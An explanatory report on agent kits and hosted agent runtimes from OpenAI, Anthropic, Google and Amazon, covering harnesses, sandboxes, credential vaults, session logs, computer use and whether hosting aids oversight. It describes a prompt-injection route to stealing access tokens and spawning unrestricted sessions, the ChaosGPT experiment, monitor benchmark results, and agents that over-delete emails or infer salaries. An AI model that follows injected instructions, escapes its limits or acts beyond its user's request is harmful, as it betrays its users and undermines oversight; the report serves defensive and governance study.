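# Agent SDKs and hosted agent platforms from frontier AI developers: do they bring agent building back under the developers' safeguards?

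## What an agent is made of and who used to build it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a command line, reads the results and continues. The model itself only takes in and returns text, so another program has to turn that text into action. At first, developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) sold access to the model and left their customers to write that program. Builders, the outside people and firms who wrote these programs, made most of the early agents.

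Developers now sell the program too, as an agent kit (a code library, or SDK, that the builder runs on its own machines), as a hosted runtime (a service that runs the agent on the developer's servers), and inside finished products that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Some people expect this to bring agents back under the developers' safeguards, which are the classifiers, usage rules, default restrictions and account bans that developers use to try to prevent, detect or stop harm. Others think it mainly lets more people build agents, and sooner. Still others see a danger in so few companies having that control. The disagreement depends partly on which parts of an agent have moved from outside builders to the developers, so the report describes the parts first.

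### The parts and the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model cannot open the file itself, so it returns structured text that names a tool (the shell, which runs commands) and a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call, and then the user can reply.

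In pseudocode the whole procedure takes a few lines:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's task]

repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = run(tool call)
        add result to history
```

The history grows with every pass, and Codex sends all of it to the model each time. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the history may outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. The harness then replaces the older material with a summary.

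The agent acts on the outside world when the harness runs the line `result = run(tool call)`. Whoever writes the harness decides whether to put a check before that line, such as asking a human for approval or comparing the call against a list of forbidden commands.

Tools are ordinary programs with a description the model can read, which gives the tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it takes. Bolin's sample list has a shell, a planning tool, a web search run on OpenAI's servers, and a weather forecast that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside services to agents.

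Most agents that write code also have a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where they run commands and edit files, which confines the damage from a bad command. The sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. In Codex, Bolin notes, it covers only the shell tool that OpenAI supplies. Tools provided through MCP are outside it and have to enforce their own limits.

An agent that sends mail or changes a company's code also needs credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, and where these are stored affects how easily an attacker can steal them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept every part of the agent in a single container, so code written by the model ran beside the tokens. An attacker could plant instructions in text the agent was going to read, a technique known as prompt injection, and get the model to read the tokens from its environment.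 The attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic fixed this by storing the tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

The last part is the session log, the stored record of every model call, tool call and result in one run. The log keeps everything, unlike the history in the pseudocode, which the harness trims to fit the context window. An agent can use the log to resume after a crash, and a person can use it to work out what an agent did during an hour of unsupervised work. Whoever holds the log can therefore find this out more easily than anyone else.

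### Building around a bare model call

When Anthropic opened its model to outside programmers in 2023, the interface was "tokens in, tokens out", as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) puts it. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each request returned one reply, and the customer's application decided what to do next. Anyone who wanted an agent had to write the loop, connect the tools and find somewhere to run it.

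Open-source projects soon made this easier. In October 2022 Harrison Chase released LangChain, a library of ready-made pieces for programs that use language models. It included an agent loop that searched the model's text for a line naming the next action, then carried out that action. At the end of March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video-game company, published AutoGPT. The user typed in a role and a few goals, and the program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to reply in a fixed format with its reasoning, a plan and one command, such as searching the web, changing a file or starting a helper agent. AutoGPT ran the command, saved the result and prompted the model again. By default it waited for the user's approval at each step, but a "continuous" mode removed the wait. More than 100,000 people starred the project on GitHub within weeks.

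These early agents worked badly. They repeated themselves, lost track of the goal and ran up bills, and a reply in the wrong format could stop a run. The developers began adapting their models for agents well before they offered a full harness. In November 2023, for instance, OpenAI announced a model that could request several tool calls in one message and a mode that guaranteed output in a valid format.

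Builders also had to keep adjusting their harnesses to each new model. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as it neared the end of its context window, so they changed the harness to clear the context periodically. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, and the fix was no longer needed. Anthropic lists other tasks involved in turning a prototype into a working service: hosting, saving progress, storing files, isolating the code that the model writes, providing safe access to credentials, and tracing what happened. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this list because it sells a service that handles these tasks, but none of them is specific to its models.

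### Why this worried people who study misalignment

A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what people want from it. Writers on the subject had long distinguished systems that answer questions from systems that act, and some hoped the first kind would be safer because a person would read each answer and decide whether to act on it. With an agent, there may be no such person. A harness lets the model act on its own output, see what happened and try again, and it gives the model access to whatever files, money and passwords the builder connects. A misaligned system would need these abilities and this access to do lasting harm.

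The loop above was nearly all that separated a question-answering system from an agent, and anyone with an account could write it in an afternoon. A developer might decide, for good reasons, to sell only question-answering systems, but that decision would have little effect on whether people ran agents built on them.

Tests before release did not close the gap either. Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run the model in a simple loop to test whether it could copy itself and gather resources. The versions that the center tested failed in these preliminary experiments. But such a result holds only for the harness tested, and builders went on to write thousands of others. A better harness can improve the same model's performance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) quotes a customer who reported that its score on an internal evaluation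 rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it moved to OpenAI's harness. A testimonial on a product page is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but few people who build agents would dispute that a better harness helps.

Each model call went through the developers' servers under their terms of use, so they had some visibility, and they could close an account. But they received only a series of separate requests. They did not control the code that ran between requests, and a builder had no duty to tell them that the requests came from an agent or what the agent could access.

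ChaosGPT, an anonymous experiment from April 2023, is a crude example of the worry. Someone ran AutoGPT in continuous mode with instructions to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted some grandiose messages on Twitter and made no progress toward its goal. The episode is mainly evidence about access, since no one at OpenAI had to approve the goal, the tools or the lack of a human check. The models of 2023 were too weak for this to matter much, and people who worried about it were thinking of more capable later models.

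### The developers move in

OpenAI was the first developer to take over some of this work. It announced its Assistants API at a conference on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*) and called it a "first step" towards helping customers build "agent-like experiences". The service stored the conversation and ran the model's Python code in a sandbox, both on OpenAI's side. OpenAI was therefore handling some of the record-keeping and execution more than a year before the well-known kits appeared.

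OpenAI released an experimental kit named Swarm in 2024. On 11 March 2025 it replaced Swarm with the Agents SDK, an open-source library. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) introduced the SDK together with a new interface for model calls. Google released its own open-source kit, the Agent Development Kit, in April 2025.

Anthropic launched Claude Code, a coding agent, earlier in 2025, and customers wanted to use the same underlying software for other kinds of work. Anthropic released that software as the Claude Agent SDK, alongside a new model, on 29 September 2025, the date on its engineering post about the kit. Models were also improving quickly at the kinds of tasks agents do. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which humans score about 72%, OpenAI's best model had scored 38.1% in March. The new Claude model scored 61.4%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude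 Sonnet 4.5*.

A week later, on 6 October 2025, OpenAI announced a bundle of tools called AgentKit. Its main tool was Agent Builder, a canvas on which people who knew little programming could draw an agent as a set of connected boxes.

The hosted runtimes date from 2026. Anthropic released Claude Managed Agents in public beta on 8 April. Anthropic's *Agenti Claude gestiti* (2026), the launch post on its Italian site, promises to cut the time from prototype to launch from months to days. On 15 April, OpenAI added sandbox support and a harness for working with files and commands to its Agents SDK, according to the company's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). On 10 September, it released the Agents API in public beta. With this API, OpenAI itself runs the harness behind Codex.

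OpenAI's closure of Agent Builder sent some agents back to builders' own machines and drew others further into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 August 2026 as the closing date for the Assistants API and 30 November 2026 for Agent Builder. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) advised customers who wanted to keep their Agent Builder workflows as code to move to the Agents SDK, which they run themselves, and pointed others to agents inside ChatGPT.

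### Three meanings of recentralization

Recentralization is a convenient word for all this, but it can mean any of three changes, and they need not come together.

One change is in who writes the harness. If thousands of builders use the same kit, its defaults reach all of them, including any default about when the agent should stop and ask a human. A builder can still switch a default off, or rewrite the code if it is open source.

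Who runs the harness can also change. Whoever runs it can keep the session log, interrupt the agent partway through a job and fix a fault for every customer at once, none of which a developer can do just by publishing code.

The remaining change is in who sets and enforces the rules. Developers always kept some of this control, since their terms covered even a bare model call. It is still unclear whether their rules now cover the agent's actions as well as the text going into and out of the model.

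With the Agents SDK of March 2025, the company that writes an agent's harness need not run the agent or supply its model. OpenAI writes the harness, and builders put it into their own Python programs and run them wherever they like. OpenAI also designed the kit to work with other companies' models, provided that they accept requests in a common format. The kit contains "guardrails", which check what goes into an agent and what comes out, but the builder configures them. If a builder leaves them out and connects a rival's model, OpenAI has written the agent's central code but doesn't run the agent and has no model access to withdraw if it misbehaves. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of OpenAI's ability to stop agents built with the kit.

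Other products combine the three differently. The Claude Agent SDK also runs in the builder's process, but Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* applies the company's commercial terms to its use, even in products that the builder sells to others. Anthropic writes the harness and sets some of the rules, while the builder runs it.

Either the builder or OpenAI can run the Codex harness. Its code is public, and a builder can run it on a laptop. Bolin explains that the builder can then point it at any server that follows the same interface, including ones OpenAI doesn't own. If the builder calls the Agents API instead, OpenAI runs the harness and manages the sessions. Even then, OpenAI lets the customer keep the sandbox on the customer's own infrastructure, so the loop runs on OpenAI's machines while the commands run on the customer's.

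## How developer kits, hosted runtimes and computer-use products work

The launch post for OpenAI's Agents API includes a sample agent that investigates why a web service has started returning more server errors (5xx errors) than usual, a common job in software operations. The agent examines the last half hour and divides the work among three subagents, which are helper agents that each keep their own history. One looks at recent changes to the software, another at the errors, and the third at the other services that the web service depends on. The main agent combines their reports and saves the findings, the evidence and a recommended fix as files.

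A builder could make this agent with a plain model API, an agent kit or a hosted runtime. OpenAI sells all three and rates the builder's effort as high with the plain API, medium with the kit and low with the hosted runtime.

### The same agent built three ways

The plain API is OpenAI's Responses API, which returns a model's reply to a request. OpenAI will store the conversation if the builder wants, and it can run a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The builder writes the rest, which for the error-rate agent includes a loop for the main agent, a loop for each subagent, and code to run the subagents at the same time and merge what they find. The builder also has to summarize long histories, isolate the scripts the model writes, protect the password to the company's monitoring system and recover from crashes.

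OpenAI's kit, the Agents SDK, supplies most of that code, but the builder still runs it. In an example OpenAI published with the April 2026 version, an agent compares two years of a company's accounts. The builder names the agent, picks a model, writes two short sentences of instructions, and describes the agent's workspace in a manifest that lists the files it needs. The kit's runner then carries out the whole loop. The kit also includes tools for running commands and editing files, and connections to seven companies that rent out sandboxes. In April OpenAI still listed subagents as a planned feature, so a builder who wanted three of them would have defined three ordinary agents and written the code to coordinate them.

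OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the guide to this part of the kit, separates the harness from the sandbox, which it calls compute. The harness also handles approvals and keeps the records. It runs in the builder's application, so the builder decides which actions need a person's approval and where the records go. The kit periodically saves the agent's state outside the sandbox, so if the sandbox fails, the kit can load the latest copy into a new one and continue from there. The builder has to keep the application itself running.

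With the Agents API, the builder describes the agent and the task in a single request. In plain words, the request for the error-rate agent amounts to this:

```
model:        GPT-6 Astra
tools:        the company's monitoring service, through MCP
subagents:    allowed, at most 3 at once
credentials:  a reference to a vault of stored secrets
environment:  a sandbox on OpenAI's servers
task:         find the cause of the errors, save findings and a fix
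```

According to *Agents API*, OpenAI's main guide to the service, OpenAI then sets up the sandbox and starts the agent once the sandbox is ready. The harness calls the model, passes the model's queries to the monitoring service and starts subagents when the model requests them. The builder's application can follow events as they arrive, send a correction mid-job, or wait for a notice that the agent has finished. At the end, OpenAI publishes copies of the output files, which the builder can download even after the sandbox is gone.

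The builder still writes the instructions, chooses the tools and credentials, and runs an application server. According to OpenAI's *Architecture* page, this server submits tasks, receives events and runs any function tools, which are pieces of the builder's code that the agent can call. If the builder adds a function that restarts the failing service, the harness sends the call to the builder's server and waits for a result. The builder can hold the call until an engineer approves it. A hosted runtime therefore lets the builder add some checks, at least for tools that run on the builder's side.

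The builder also sets the limits of the sandbox. By default, OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can contact any address on the internet, but a builder can block all access or allow only a list of up to 100 hosts. Code that the agent writes can read the sandbox's ordinary settings, so OpenAI tells builders to put secrets in the vault, which keeps the real values elsewhere. It also warns them that closing the event stream they use to watch the agent does not cancel its task.

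OpenAI charges for model tokens, tools and sandbox time, but adds no fee for the harness. Its view of managed agent services has changed quickly. In its April post about the kit, it noted that these services can restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. Five months later it launched one, which gives customers the option of supplying their own sandbox.

### Inside Claude Managed Agents

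Anthropic's hosted runtime, whose internals its engineers have described in some detail, looks much like OpenAI's from the outside. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the builder defines an agent, meaning a model with its instructions and tools, and an environment for it to work in. A session is one run of that agent in that environment. The builder's application exchanges messages, which Anthropic calls events, with the session and can interrupt it to change its direction.

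Anthropic divides the service into a harness, a sandbox and a session log. Its first version kept all three in one container, which left access tokens within reach of code written by the model. Anthropic also lost the session whenever the container failed. If a session got stuck, engineers could not tell from outside whether the harness, the network or the container had caused it, and they were reluctant to open the container because it often held a customer's data. Customers who wanted an agent to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

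In the current version, the parts run separately and communicate through a small set of calls:

| Call | What it does |
|---|---|
| `execute(name, input)` | Sends a tool call to a sandbox or other tool and returns the result as text |
| `provision({resources})` | Creates a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
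| `getSession(id)` | Gives the new harness the session's log |

Suppose the error-rate agent ran on this hosted service. The builder's application sends the task, and a harness picks it up and calls Claude. Claude first queries the monitoring service. These queries need no sandbox, so the hosted service has not created one yet. When Claude asks to run a script that sorts the errors by time, the hosted service creates a sandbox with `provision`, and the harness runs the script there with `execute`. Throughout the run, the harness logs what happens with `emitEvent`.

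Anthropic reports that creating sandboxes only on demand cut the median wait for the model's first output by about 60%, and the wait in the slowest 5% of cases by more than 90%. Under the old design, every session waited for its container before the model could begin, even if the session never used it.

The separation also makes it easier to recover from crashes. If the sandbox crashes while the script is running, the harness passes an error to Claude instead of a result. Claude can then retry, and the service sets up another sandbox. If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one with `wake`. The log contains everything the new harness needs, so it reads the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event.

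In outline, a restarted harness does the following:

```
wake(session)
log = getSession(session)

repeat:
    reply = model(selected parts of log)
    emitEvent(session, reply)
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = execute(tool name, input)
        emitEvent(session, result)
```

In this outline, a harness could still carry out an action and crash before recording the result. Its replacement would then find a request with no answer in the log and might repeat it. Repeating a query is harmless, but restarting a service or sending a payment twice could do harm. The problem is common to systems that recover from a log, and the usual remedy is to design tools so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Builders are responsible for doing this with custom tools.

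The log also helps with long jobs, where a harness's summary of earlier events may leave out a detail that later matters. The harness can use another call, `getEvents`, to fetch any section of the original log, such as the events just before a particular action, and put it back in the model's context.

Anthropic uses two methods to keep credentials away from code in the sandbox. When an agent works on a code repository, the service uses the access token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox. It then configures Git, the program that manages the code, so that the agent can upload and download changes without handling the token. For an MCP tool, such as the monitoring service in the example, the credential stays in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude sends its call to an intermediary program, called a proxy, with a separate token that identifies the session. The proxy takes the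 credential from the vault and makes the call without passing the credential to the harness.

With this arrangement, someone who takes over the sandbox through prompt injection can't copy the monitoring password and use it elsewhere. The attacker may still make the agent misuse the monitoring service while the session lasts, because the proxy will attach the password to the agent's calls. Narrow permissions would limit that damage. Anthropic calls them an obvious precaution but did not want to rely on them alone, because that means guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, says the proxy covers only MCP tools and the API calls that Anthropic supports, and advises companies to check any other service before an agent uses it.

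Anthropic charges the normal price for tokens plus $0.08 for each hour a session is active. Its launch post, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports that the service raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. The figure comes from an internal test on producing structured files, and Anthropic chose both the test and the comparison. The gains were largest on the hardest problems.

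### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

OpenAI's Agents API similarly separates the harness from the sandbox where commands run. A builder can also leave out the sandbox. The agent can then still query outside services and call the builder's functions, but it loses the built-in shell and file-editing tools. This may be enough for an agent that only answers questions about a company's error rates, and it leaves less to protect.

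Anthropic expects harnesses to change as models improve, so it designed its calls so that it could put different harnesses behind them. OpenAI instead offers one harness, Codex, and updates it with each new model. Recent additions include tool search, which loads a tool's description only when the agent needs it, and a feature that lets the model write a short program to make many tool calls and return only the useful results. A builder who writes their own loop would have to build such features themselves or do without them.

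Google entered this market on 19 May 2026. *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* (Çevik and Schmid, 2026) describes a service in which one call starts an agent and a Linux sandbox on Google's servers. According to Google's *Antigravity Agent* page, the agent uses the same harness as Antigravity, Google's own coding program. A builder adapts the agent by writing instructions in ordinary text files and registering them under a name. The application can reuse the sandbox in a later call, with its files intact.

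Google soon restored builders' ability to run their own check before any tool call, which they lose when they give up the harness. *Gemini API Managed Agents* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced "hooks" in July. These are builders' own scripts, which Google runs inside the sandbox before or after a tool call. In the paper's example, a script inspects each attempt to run code or write a file. If it returns "deny", the harness skips the call and gives the model the reason. OffDeal, an investment bank that uses the service to prepare presentations, had been unable to check company logos automatically because it had nowhere to run its checking code. It now runs the check in a hook, and the agent can use only the approved images.

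The July release also let builders schedule agents to start automatically at set times and cap the number of tokens an agent may use. An agent that reaches its cap pauses. The release changed the default model from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Agents that relied on the default switched without any change to the builder's code, and a builder who wanted the old model had to request it by name.

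Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened Bedrock Managed Agents in limited preview in April 2026. Amazon's announcement describes the service as built with OpenAI's models and agent harness. Both the agent and the model run inside AWS, according to the product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. Each agent has its own AWS identity, with permissions that the customer defines, so a company can restrict an agent with the same system it uses for its staff and programs. Each agent also logs its actions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026).

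In this arrangement, OpenAI trained the model and wrote the harness, the agent code that outside builders used to write. Another company, a cloud provider, now runs both.

### Moving the parts back to the customer

Many companies don't want an agent to work on their files on another company's servers. Anthropic has responded by letting customers run parts of its hosted runtime themselves, beginning with the sandbox. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German news item on the service, dates the change to May 2026.

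The design made this fairly easy. The harness sends a sandbox a name and some input and gets text back, so it makes no difference to the harness whose machine does the work. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* guide sets out the steps:

1. The customer's application starts a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
2. A worker, which is a program on the customer's machine, takes the session from the queue and downloads the instructions and stored notes that the agent needs.
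3. Claude runs on Anthropic's side and requests a tool call.
4. The worker carries out the call on the customer's machine and sends back the result.

The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the customer does not have to open its network to incoming ones. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue. The files and repositories themselves stay within the customer's own boundary, according to Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents*, but the contents the agent reads go to Anthropic as tool results because the model needs them to choose its next step.

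Anthropic introduced a related feature, MCP tunnels, at the same time. A small program inside the company's network opens a connection to Anthropic, and the harness uses that connection to reach private services. A tunnel could let the error-rate agent query a monitoring system behind the company's firewall, even if the agent's scripts ran in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

Customers who run the sandbox also take on most of its security. According to Anthropic's *Security model* page for self-hosted sandboxes, the customer is responsible for limiting what the sandbox can contact on the internet, protecting the worker's key and keeping tools from interfering with one another. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox and would not notice if someone had tampered with its software. For example, a customer can mark a set of the notes an agent keeps between sessions as read-only, and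 Anthropic will then refuse changes to the stored original. But a command the agent runs in the sandbox can still alter the working copy there, and later steps in the session will read the altered copy. To prevent this, the customer has to remove the agent's command line and any custom tool that can write files.

OpenAI's Agents API also allows self-hosted sandboxes, on anything from a rented server to a laptop. The builder starts the machine and connects a program called an executor, which runs the commands that OpenAI's harness sends. The executor needs a key. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, warns in its *OpenAI Agents API* guide that code written by the agent can read this key. E2B therefore tells builders to create a restricted key for the executor and keep the application's main key out of the sandbox.

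On 12 November 2026, Anthropic announced a private beta that lets customers run the whole service themselves (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The customer operates the server containing the harness, the database that holds the session logs, and the workers, and can keep credentials in its own secret store. Agents built for the hosted version use the same core API, so a company can move them without rewriting them. Anthropic controls who may join the beta. Customers also have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to Owen's *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (2026), which cites a report in The New Stack.

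The model is the one part that customers cannot take in-house. They can send model requests to Anthropic or to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which offer Claude through their clouds. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) compared the announcement with Anthropic's technical documents, without having used the beta, and found the announcement's title too broad because each model call leaves the customer's network, carrying what the agent has read, including file contents and command output. A list of permitted hosts limits where the agent can connect but not what reaches the model. The documents also indicate that the customer's server contacts Anthropic only if the customer uses Anthropic's own API for the model. A company that gets Claude through Amazon can therefore run Anthropic's harness without sending Anthropic anything directly.

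The table shows who holds each part of an agent under these arrangements. The customer is the builder or the builder's company.

| Arrangement | Harness | Sandbox | Credentials | Session log | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model API | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer, or the developer if the customer chooses | Developer |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Customer, with OpenAI's code | Customer or a sandbox company | Customer | Customer, or partly OpenAI if the customer chooses | OpenAI, or another company the customer chooses |
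| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's vault | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Agents API, self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI | Customer or a sandbox company | OpenAI's vault, plus any the customer puts in the sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer or a sandbox company | Anthropic, plus any the customer puts in the sandbox | Anthropic | Anthropic |
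| Claude Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Customer, with Anthropic's code | Customer | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
| Google Managed Agents | Google | Google | Not specified at launch | Google | Google |
| Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents | Amazon, with OpenAI's code | Amazon by default | AWS identities, with permissions set by the customer | Within AWS | Amazon, running OpenAI's model |

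In most rows, whoever runs the harness keeps the session log, so self-hosting the sandbox alone usually doesn't move the log to the customer. Only the fully self-hosted arrangement moves both Anthropic's harness and the log to the customer.

### Operating a computer through its screen

All these services rely on the agent reaching other software through a command line, an MCP connection or some other interface for programs. A lot of software has no such interface, or offers one only to certain customers. Computer use lets the agent operate this software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would.

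The procedure is a version of the ordinary agent loop. The harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model with the task. The model returns one action, such as a click at a certain position, some text to type or a scroll down the page. The harness carries it out and takes a new picture, which shows the model whether the action worked:

```
repeat:
    picture = screenshot()
    action = model(task, earlier steps, picture)
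    if action is "finished": stop
    if action needs approval: ask the user, and stop if refused
    carry out action
```

If the company's monitoring service had only a web page, the error-rate agent could use it this way. It would open the page, click the time-period menu, choose the last 30 minutes and read the chart from the next screenshot. Each step takes another call to the model, so this is slower than a direct query, but it needs no cooperation from the service's maker.

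Computer use makes it harder to check each action before it happens. If an agent calls a tool named "restart service", a few lines of code can recognize the name and ask a person to approve. But the harness receives a click only as a position on the screen, and the same click could close an advertisement or confirm a purchase, depending on what the page shows. The system has to interpret the screen to determine which clicks need approval, so it must rely on the model's judgment or on a second model that monitors it.

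Developers sell computer use to builders as a tool. OpenAI, for example, lists a sample application for it among its API materials. The developer supplies a model that can read screens and choose actions. The builder supplies a browser or virtual machine, writes the code that performs the clicks and returns screenshots, and decides what happens before a risky action. If the builder leaves out an approval step, the agent acts without approval unless the developer's own rules or checks intervene.

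In the finished products, the developer builds the approval step. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a system that works on its own virtual computer and asks permission before consequential actions. The user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, works in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems. An agent on a separate virtual computer starts without access to those accounts, so the user has to sign in to each one it needs.

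OpenAI has also brought computer use to people's own machines. Particle.news' *OpenAI Recasts Codex as a Desktop Superapp With Mac Computer Control* reports that an update to Codex lets it see a Mac's screen, move the cursor, click and type while the user does something else. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product for office tasks, has a built-in browser and can run jobs on a schedule or in response to events such as the arrival of an email. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stresses that the user decides what the agent can access and when it needs approval.

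Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, need even less attention from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them always-on agents. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. The user can contact a Dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Microsoft Teams and give it an ongoing responsibility. In one example from *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

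The user of ChatGPT agent can watch the browser and step in. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot continues after the user has closed the app. Often no one is watching, so requests for approval matter more, because they may be the only way the user learns of an action before it happens. For example, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes purchases with the user's approval. Ortiz also reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's password manager or from 1Password.

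At first, people with personal accounts could use Dots only if they subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December 2026. Dots are on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses.

A finished product of this kind has no outside builder. OpenAI writes the harness, supplies the model and runs the agent's computer. It also decides, for every Dot, which actions need the user's approval. The user sets a goal, grants access to accounts, and approves or refuses those actions. Someone with no programming experience can therefore use an agent that works for weeks across email, shopping sites and office software. In 2023 they would have needed to find a builder or install something like AutoGPT.

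## The case that central platforms bring agents inside safeguards

In 2023, the person behind ChaosGPT ran the agent's loop, and OpenAI supplied only the model. If someone built the same agent on OpenAI's hosted runtime today, OpenAI would run the loop. It would have the agent's goal, its list of tools and a record of each step, and it could stop the agent partway through. Some people think this improves safety and will matter more as agents become more capable.

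The argument rests on four claims. An agent usually does harm over a series of actions, so the company that runs the loop is best placed to notice it. Specialists who build security once will do it better than thousands of builders working separately. A company that hosts a harness can fix it for every agent at once. And a hosted agent belongs to a known customer, whom the company can warn or cut off. Anthropic and OpenAI make parts of this argument when they describe their products. AI governance researchers make other parts, though they don't recommend that developers host everyone's agents.

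### Seeing the whole run

In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) describes agents that cause harm without being attacked or misused. In one example, a user wants to delete last month's emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes all of last month's emails and every email from that person. In another, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it had permission to read. Someone checking each document separately would find nothing wrong, but someone who saw the whole sequence might notice that the agent was working out salaries. Anthropic calls the harness "the natural home for observability and verification" because every action passes through it.

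In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) approach the question from governance. They define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why, and discuss three ways to get it: identifiers that show which agent is behind an action, real-time monitoring, and logs for later investigation. The company that runs an agent can do all three because it has access to the agent's inputs and outputs. Real-time monitoring would let it pause an agent that is moving an unusually large sum until the user confirms. Logs would help with harms that emerge more slowly, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire, which may take months to show.

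Oversight is harder in what Chan and colleagues (2024) call decentralized deployments, where users download a model and run the agent on their own or rented machines, or combine systems from several companies. They suggest that cloud companies could look for very large deployments, and that banks and websites could refuse agents without identifiers. But a cloud company might not notice a small deployment, and a website might mistake an agent for a person if it uses the site as a person would. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write that "no intermediaries can monitor the activities of agents that are locally run". They propose that the people and agents who deal with a locally run agent report incidents, but these reports would help only after something had gone wrong.

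However, a developer can see much of a run without hosting it. The 2024 paper counts a company that serves only the model as having access to an agent's inputs and outputs. A builder's harness sends the model the results of earlier steps, and the model's reply contains the next tool call, so both pass through the developer's servers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content instead scored 0.52 on prompt injection. The successful monitors used the agent's responses, which the developer's model produces even when a builder runs the harness.

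Hosting still gives the developer more ways to monitor and stop an agent than a plain API does. With a plain API, the developer has to work out which requests belong to the same agent, and it misses any steps that the builder sends to another company's model. It also can't see what a script does on the builder's machine unless the harness passes the results to the model. A company that runs both the harness and the sandbox could watch the script, end it while it is running and withdraw the agent's credentials. This gain is smaller than the comparison with ChaosGPT suggests, and customers who host their own sandboxes give up part of it.

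Even with better records, a developer may still be unsure what an agent is doing. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents work at a speed and scale that defeat traditional monitoring, and that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it operates. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that if one company's agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent, the first company would not see the effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behavior as less mature.

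### Security built once

The case for specialists has support from people who sell no agent platform. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks, depending on what each one reads, what it may do, how well its sandbox isolates it, what records it leaves and when a person has to approve an action. With a plain API, the builder decides all of this.

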